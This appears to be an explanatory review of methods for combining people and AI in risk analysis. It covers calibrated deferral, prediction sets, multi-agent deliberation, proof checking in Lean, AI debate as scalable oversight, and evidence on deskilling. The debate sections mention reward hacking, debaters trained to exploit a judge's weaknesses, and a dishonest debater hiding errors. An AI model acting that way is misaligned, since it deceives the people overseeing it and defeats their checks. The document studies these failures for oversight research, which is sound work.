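An organisation can also choose the cut-off by having experts grade a sample of the AI's answers instead of relying on the AI's confidence. In Cho and Sun (2026), *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, one AI answers a question, a second scores the answer, and the first tries again if the score is too low. Answers that pass within a set number of attempts go out without human review, and people handle the rest. Before the system goes live, experts grade pilot answers. The organisation then uses a statistical test to select only combinations of pass mark and maximum number of attempts that keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

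On questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5 per cent, the share of answers the AI could release without review rose from 2.5 to 24 per cent as experts graded more answers. About 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3 per cent of the answers.

This kind of guarantee requires a lot of expert grading when errors are rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a single rule has an error rate below 5 per cent, experts must grade at least 59 answers and find no mistakes (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). For an error rate below one in a thousand, they must grade about 3,000, again with no mistakes. The guarantee holds only if later cases resemble the pilot cases and nobody changes the AI.

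### Narrowing the options or averaging the answers

A prediction set is an AI's shortlist of possible answers, from which a person makes every decision. The usual method, conformal prediction, starts by running the AI on past cases with known answers. Researchers then find a cut-off that the AI's probability for the right answer exceeded in, say, 90 per cent of those cases. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose probability is above the cut-off.

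Suppose an engineer sees only the possible causes of a voltage alarm to which an AI gives a probability of at least 5 per cent. If the probabilities are 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1 per cent, the engineer sees the first three causes. If one cause has a probability of 97 per cent, the engineer sees only that one, so the length of the list also shows how uncertain the AI is. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with lists of this kind than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often.

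Hullman, Wu and colleagues are more doubtful in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), because the guarantee is an average over many cases and it is unclear how it relates to what a decision-maker needs. A set that contains the right cause for 90 per cent of all alarms could contain it far less often for the rare, dangerous ones.

Short lists of possible answers may also do little to help people catch the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

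When a person's estimate and an AI's are combined in a weighted average, neither can sway the other. Suppose an engineer's estimates of how much power a storm will cut off are typically wrong by 200 megawatts and an AI's by 100, and neither's are consistently too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the best average gives the AI 80 per cent of the weight and has a typical error of 89 megawatts. Equal weights give a typical error of 112 megawatts, which is worse than using the AI alone. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best average gives the engineer no weight.

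An analyst therefore needs past outcomes to set the weights. Peng and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no decisions, an average made without past outcomes can be less accurate than either partner alone.

### Do several AIs check one another?

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether deliberation, which often helps human forecasters, also helps models. The models worked in groups of three, and each first forecast 202 yes-or-no questions separately. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and revised its own. The group's forecast was the median. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others were three copies of one model.

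The scores below are log losses, so lower is better. Each is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the forecast probability of what actually happened.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | *p*-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
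| Copies of one model | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation reduced the log loss of different models by about 4 per cent but did not help copies of the same model. Copies probably make the same errors, so reading one another's reasons gives them little new information. The evidence is weak, because only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not be after a standard correction for running four tests.

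Copies of one model may still improve a written analysis. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), each of eight models played several medical specialists, who wrote separate opinions on a difficult case and then agreed on a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, including factual grounding and coherent reasoning. However, an AI judge gave the scores. The joint reports also took more computing, and one model might have gained as much by revising its own draft. The paper also cites evidence that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view.

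In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between them. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

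With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. Two weaker models had gaps of about 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore does not show how a team will behave.

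Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a group may fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap, but they explain the news results less well.

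Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Giving them a group chat did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. A similar remedy worked when teams wrote consulting proposals, although only some models had a clear gap on that task. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

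Dividing a question can also remove what an analyst is looking for. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine parts each and send people the parts it was unsure about. This seemed to help with long texts and web searches, but not with detecting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening but none about whether the speaker was deceptive. Similarly, reviewing a power grid one component at a time could miss how the components interact.

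An AI that checks a tool's output also needs to know which claims to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models false notes about computer code, presented as the output of an analysis program. False notes that a safety check existed lowered the models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling models to be careful did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step recovered 12 points for one model. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

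### Which arrangements suit slow analysis?

Researchers have tested deferral and prediction sets mainly on quick questions with known answers. Both could help with repetitive parts of risk analysis, such as sorting incident reports or deciding which of several known faults set off an alarm. Neither suits the search for unknown hazards, because an AI cannot hand a person a case it never thought of, and a prediction set needs a complete list of possible answers. Averaging works for probabilities and quantities, but someone must first decide what to estimate.

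The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closer to open-ended work, but its cases took about ten minutes and gave physicians all the information in advance. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a task more like a safety review. They asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies with alternatives, conditions for choosing each one, and fallback plans. A panel of 20 senior physicians had specified what a good strategy for each of the 40 cases should contain.

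Physicians' strategies averaged 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with reference material and 66 with an AI system that drew on the same material. The AI's own strategies were shorter but scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it had helped. The score measures how much of the required content a strategy includes, so physicians may have lost points by leaving out what they considered obvious. Good ideas that the panel had missed earned no points, and nobody followed patients to see which strategies worked.

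For a grid safety review, the best-supported choice is for the engineers and the AI to write separate hazard lists before either sees the other's. This keeps the engineers from anchoring on the AI's list and the AI from copying theirs. The overlap between the lists can also be used to estimate how many hazards both have missed. The AI can then compare the lists and, for each link in an accident sequence, give evidence that an engineer can check quickly. One named person should be responsible for interactions across the whole grid, and reviewers should check the AI's assurances of safety at least as carefully as its warnings. Each step has some experimental support, but the experiments used tasks that took minutes or hours, whereas a grid review can take months.

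## Can people check an analysis they could not have produced?

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a person looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 by trying primes in order would test more than 20 before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only one multiplication. This difference is the main reason to hope that people can supervise AI systems that are better than them at analysing risks. Researchers call methods for this kind of supervision scalable oversight.

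The size of the gap depends on what the AI produces:

| AI's output | How someone can check it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | A computer verifies every step | The theorem may not answer the practical question |
| A computer program | Programmers run tests | The program may fail on inputs nobody tested |
| A warning about one chain of failures | Engineers simulate that chain | The simulation may differ from the real system |
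| A judgement that a risk is small | No short check exists | The analysis may have left something out |

Tests of even a simple program cover only a sample of what it might do. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer running a million tests a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all.

A judgement that a risk is small is hard to check because it means that something does not exist, such as a likely way for a power grid to collapse. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that something does not exist. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, covers infinitely many cases at once to show that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. But a proof that a grid cannot collapse would have to start from a mathematical model of the grid. The grid could still collapse if the model left out a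 badly set relay, even if the proof contained no errors.

### What people must check in a computer-checked proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code leaves out the word "positive", and Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

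When a computer checks a proof, people only have to read the statement of the theorem, which can still be a big job. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To confirm that Axiom's AI proved the intended theorem, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is the proof itself, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

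Lean code sometimes proves less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that month, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers translated into Lean by AI, carries a notice that people still need to verify that each formal statement matches its paper.

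### A proved theorem and an unproved judgement

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and is meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that computers checked the proofs in Lean, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

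Organisations needed to know whether the attack threatened ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards based on lattices. ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company. The proof could not answer this question because its theorem describes how the amount of computation an attack needs grows as one dimension of the lattice, called the degree, becomes extremely large. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standards use small, fixed degrees.

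A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, where *n* is the degree, and a new one takes 2 to the power 20(log₂ *n*)². The new formula has the same general shape as Anthropic's result, but the 20 is made up.

| Degree (*n*) | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
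| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack is far better than the old one at large degrees but useless at 256, the degree that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. If someone could cut the 20 to 1.5, the new attack would need only 2⁹⁶ steps at degree 256 and would beat the old one. The theorem does not show whether such an improvement is possible.

A panel of cryptographers had to judge the AI's results, which Anthropic gave to several of them two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need, so its check of the AI's work relied partly on AI.

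The panel also expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and left open whether the improvements would endanger the standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, combine systems based on different mathematics, and make each system easy to replace. These precautions would limit the damage if the panel's judgement was wrong. NIST (2026), the agency that sets the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

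Other cryptographers can at least read Anthropic's papers and dispute the panel's estimate. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, the day before NIST's statement, US cybersecurity officials said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can test such an assurance only if they can read the research behind it.

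### Is it enough to know that an answer is right?

The panel's advice depended on knowing why the attack works, not just that it existed. The attack exploits the algebraic structure that makes the standards efficient. Knowing this, the panel could tell which systems were exposed and recommend developing others built differently.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that companies racing to solve famous problems will produce true statements faster than mathematicians can absorb them. They also point out that people have traditionally learned to understand a field and ask new questions by working on its problems for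 years.

Some mathematicians disagree. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, argues in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that many mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. On this view, proofs that machines produce and verify give mathematicians more such theorems to build on.

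An engineer can safely use a verified calculation without following every step. But the people who run a dam need to know why it is safe so that they can recognise when it no longer is, such as when fallen trees block the spillway that carries floodwater past the dam.

### Letting two AIs argue

If people cannot follow a whole analysis, a second AI might show them which parts to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. Each debater wins by exposing flaws in the other's argument, so the dispute should narrow to a point the judge can check. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

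Suppose a judge has to decide whether a dam's spillway is adequate. The dam must withstand a flood of 2,900 cubic metres of water per second, and the reservoir is already full. A standard formula gives the most water the spillway can carry:

flow = 2.1 × width × height¹·⁵

The height is how far the water can rise above the spillway's lip before it flows over the dam itself, which can destroy a dam made of earth. The debate might go like this:

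1. Debater A argues that the spillway is adequate. It is 100 metres wide and the water can rise 6 metres, so it can carry 2.1 × 100 × 6¹·⁵ = 3,086 cubic metres per second.
2. Debater B accepts the flood estimate, the formula and the width, but disputes the height. The 6 metres comes from the original drawings, and the dam has since settled.
3. A replies that engineers later raised the top of the dam. B replies that they raised only the middle, and that last year's survey shows the left end still half a metre too low.
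4. The judge looks up the left end in the survey. If the height there is 5.5 metres, the spillway can carry only 2,709 cubic metres per second before water flows over the dam, so B is right.

The judge only had to read one number, not redo the flood study. The same approach could work for much longer analyses. If an argument has 1,024 steps and B can always say which half contains the mistake, ten rounds of halving will find the faulty step.

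Debate could even provide some evidence that a risk is small. Suppose one safety case in five contains a serious flaw, and B finds and proves 90 per cent of such flaws. If B tries hard and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent (0.02/0.82). If B shares many of A's blind spots and would find only half of the flaws, the chance falls only to 11 per cent (0.1/0.9).

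Those blind spots matter in the dam example, because both debaters accepted the flood estimate. If both had learned from the same 40 years of river records, they might both fail to notice that the estimate was too low. Even if B disputed it, the judge could not look up the true size of a flood that occurs once in 10,000 years.

### When nobody can find the mistake

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake where neither debater can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

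Someone checking an analysis may be able to tell that it contains an error but not where the error is. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime and splits this into a thousand smaller claims, each ruling out factors in a certain range. If the number is not prime, B can quickly show this with the Miller–Rabin test, which does not find the factors. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them, so B may know that at least one of A's claims is false without being able to say which, and A may not know either.

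An analysis of a dam could have the same weakness. A might list a thousand ways the dam could fail and put the total risk at one in 10,000 per year. B might know from similar dams that the total is too low, but not which scenarios A has underestimated. If one of the thousand estimates is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

In prover-estimator debate, B estimates how likely each claim is to be true and does not have to find the false one. A then has to pick a claim and show that B's estimate is wrong. Suppose B gives each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9 per cent. These estimates together imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to cast doubt on A's conclusion. A cannot find the false claim, so the most A can do is show that the probability of some true claim should be 100 per cent instead of 99.9, which hardly helps A's case.

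The researchers proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate without far more computing power than the opponent. Their proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not change the overall answer. Complex risks often lack this stability. In the earlier feedback example, where each megawatt lost causes a further loss of *r* megawatts, raising *r* from 0.9 to 1 turned a limited power cut into a total blackout.

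### How well do people judge debates?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic.

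Participants chose which of two statements they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Another group instead saw a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Debate is usually compared with a single adviser because people normally get advice from one AI.

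| Arrangement | Right before | Right after | *p*-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, raising the number correct from 38 out of 92 to 53. But that is only 57.6 per cent, still close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Random guessing would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9 per cent of the time.

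The comparison with the single adviser is also weaker than it looks. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so some of its gain could have come from people abandoning false beliefs and guessing instead. The adviser group started at about 50 per cent, so it could not have gained in this way. The groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with groups this small.

Voting helps because judges' mistakes partly cancel out. If three judges are each right 57.6 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 61.3 per cent of the time, close to the observed 62.5 per cent. Weighted voting counts each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 90 out of 100 outvotes two with 40 each. But a simple majority would need about 70 independent judges, each right 57.6 per cent of the time, to be right 90 per cent of the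 time, and people who read the same debate are unlikely to err independently. Carro and colleagues calculated both voting results by regrouping answers from their other experiments, so a new trial should test them.

Discussion did not improve accuracy. In the groups that discussed the debate, 63 per cent were right after reading it and 62 per cent after the discussion. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of participants were right after reading a debate, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. An organisation could accept the high-confidence verdicts and investigate the rest, but only about 28 per cent of verdicts met that threshold, and a quarter of those were wrong.

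AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already and had little to learn from a debate. When the researchers instructed models to start with true or false beliefs, the results were again mixed.

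Panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. In panels of three copies of Sonnet, judges in the minority after a debate switched to the majority view more often when they had been right (25.8 per cent) than when they had been wrong (17.7 per cent). Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models and assigned personalities, from 58 to 64 per cent. Schneider and Schramm similarly found that deliberation improved forecasts by different models but not by copies of one model.

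The questions were also much simpler than a risk analysis. Most required a fact the participant didn't know, and none required following a long chain of reasoning. No subject experts had checked the statements, and the debaters defended assigned positions instead of their own analyses.

### What a critic has to add

Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results, which Carro and colleagues attribute partly to what the judge could see. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat a single adviser when debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

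In risk analysis, people sometimes lack information and sometimes cannot follow the reasoning. An engineer who has not read the dam survey can learn a lot from a debater who quotes the right page. There is weaker evidence that debate helps an engineer who has all the documents but cannot follow the flood model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied that harder situation using AI judges. A strong model proposed and defended a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Unlike Carro's debaters, the critic could choose its own side. The researchers used test cases and answer keys to score the judges with and without the critic, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

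| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The three large gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles, yet a critic made it much better at judging solutions from a model that could solve 62.5 per cent. This is direct evidence that a critic can help a judge check work the judge usually could not have produced, at least when the critic can point to a specific error, such as an input on which a program fails.

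Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the successes, but not in the failures. The judge also tested the critic's objections in the successes, whereas in the failures it mostly summarised them without checking. It is plausible that success depends on these two conditions, but this hypothesis needs more tests because the study covered only five pairs of models.

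Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. The method therefore takes less work, but these gains did not come from the gradual narrowing of a dispute shown in the spillway example. Narrowing may matter more when an analysis is too long for the judge to read, a case this experiment did not test.

Researchers are also using debate to train models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns high marks without doing the task properly. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, training with debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A debater trained to win could therefore become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

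An organisation that wants an AI critic to help review dam safety could first test it by having engineers plant errors in old safety reviews. The test would measure whether the critic finds more of these errors than human reviewers do, and whether the reviewers check its objections against the documents. Some of the reviews should contain no planted errors, because a critic that objects to everything would be useless even though it would find every error.

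## Does long reliance on AI erode expertise and independent judgement?

Engineers can plant realistic errors in an old dam review because they have done such reviews themselves. If an AI did all the reviews for the next 20 years, few people might be left who could set such a test or judge whether a critic's objection was right. Older engineers could lose the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling, and younger engineers might never acquire it. So far, there is better evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill than that it makes experts lose one.

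### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the remaining tasks to operators, who then face the hardest cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

Suppose five operators share a control room that has 200 disturbances a year, of which 10 are difficult. Each operator deals with about 40 a year. If a computer takes over the easy ones, each operator deals with two, both difficult.

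Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. An operator who rarely takes the controls may overcorrect and make the process swing, then find it hard to tell whether the original fault or their own actions caused the swings. Mental skills fade too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so an out-of-practice operator may have to take over late.

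A person taking over also needs to know what the system is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the Iberian blackout, the grid lost its links to France and Morocco only about 24 seconds after it lost generation in Granada. Bainbridge called for reliable automatic responses to failures this fast, and thought people should not build the system if nobody could provide them and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

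Any loss of expertise may take decades to appear. In 1983, former manual operators were still supervising the new automated plants. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An organisation that introduces AI today could likewise see good results for as long as it employs people who learned the work without AI.

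### Did experienced doctors get worse at finding polyps?

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

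*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors, with 28 years of experience on average, at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations on days when it was off in the three months after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

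The fall is probably not due to chance, but something other than the AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but could not adjust for unrecorded differences. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking for adenomas.

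The results with the AI switched on strengthen this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was below the rate before the AI was introduced, although similar systems raised detection by an average of about 8 percentage points in randomised trials. Losing the ability to work without AI would not explain a low rate with it, so either the patients had changed or the doctors had become less attentive in general.

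The time span also makes lost skill an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would not change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to the AI. By the same reasoning, they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. If the AI did cause the fall, a more likely reason is that doctors had got used to its prompts and looked less carefully on the days without them.

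A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable.

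| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (other days still had AI) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The Norwegian doctors showed no detectable loss of skill. The less experienced group did better while using the AI, and their results after they stopped, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before they started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline seen in Poland may be temporary, disappearing once the AI is removed.

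This null result is also inconclusive. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, which does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors may also never have relied on the AI, which did not measurably help them. All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, so experience gained during the study could have hidden a loss, especially among the less experienced.

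A three-year study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues was also reassuring. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors at one centre showed no decline in performance when they did examinations without AI, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. But the research team included people who had developed the AI, and the doctors again gained three years of experience during the study.

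A better test would randomly assign clinics to start using AI now or a year later, then compare how well their doctors perform without AI over the same months. Until such a test is done, *Augmentation or erosion?* seems right to conclude that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting any harm is.

If the Polish decline is real, it also affects trials of AI. After the AI arrived, the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without it. This difference looks like a benefit only because the comparison leaves out how well the doctors did before. Budzyń and colleagues warn that earlier trials may have overstated the value of AI in this way. An organisation could make the same error if it measures augmentation by taking AI away from regular users for a day.

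### Programmers who never learned the skill

Experiments on learning can give firmer answers, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 mostly junior programmers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

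The programmers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, skills people need when they check an AI's work. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to hope for this result.

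The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | Number of people | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began by themselves, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% |
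| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, and were faster than anyone except those who had the AI write everything. But participants chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts. The groups were tiny, and the quiz came straight after the task, so the results do not show what anyone would remember a month later.

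A larger question is whether such effects add up over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using a skill from forming one and acknowledges that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can test what people have learned, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover far more people but do not show what those people could do without the AI.

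Two other studies have tried to narrow this gap. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. When asking for help cost less, they asked more often, and people who asked did worse once the help was gone. Some may have asked because they were already struggling, so the help may not have caused all of the difference.

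*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. A practice style that the study links to AI was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. One explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. Programmers with very different skills can submit the same AI-assisted code, so an employer who sees only the code cannot tell who is more skilled.

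### AI tutors with opposite results

AI can also teach. Two randomised trials published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether giving students an AI tutor helps them learn.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Teachers in half the classes used the Gemini model in about half their lessons. They introduced the topic, had pairs of students work through it with Gemini, then led a discussion and summed up. Gemini's messages were mostly guiding questions, and only 2 per cent gave a direct solution. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

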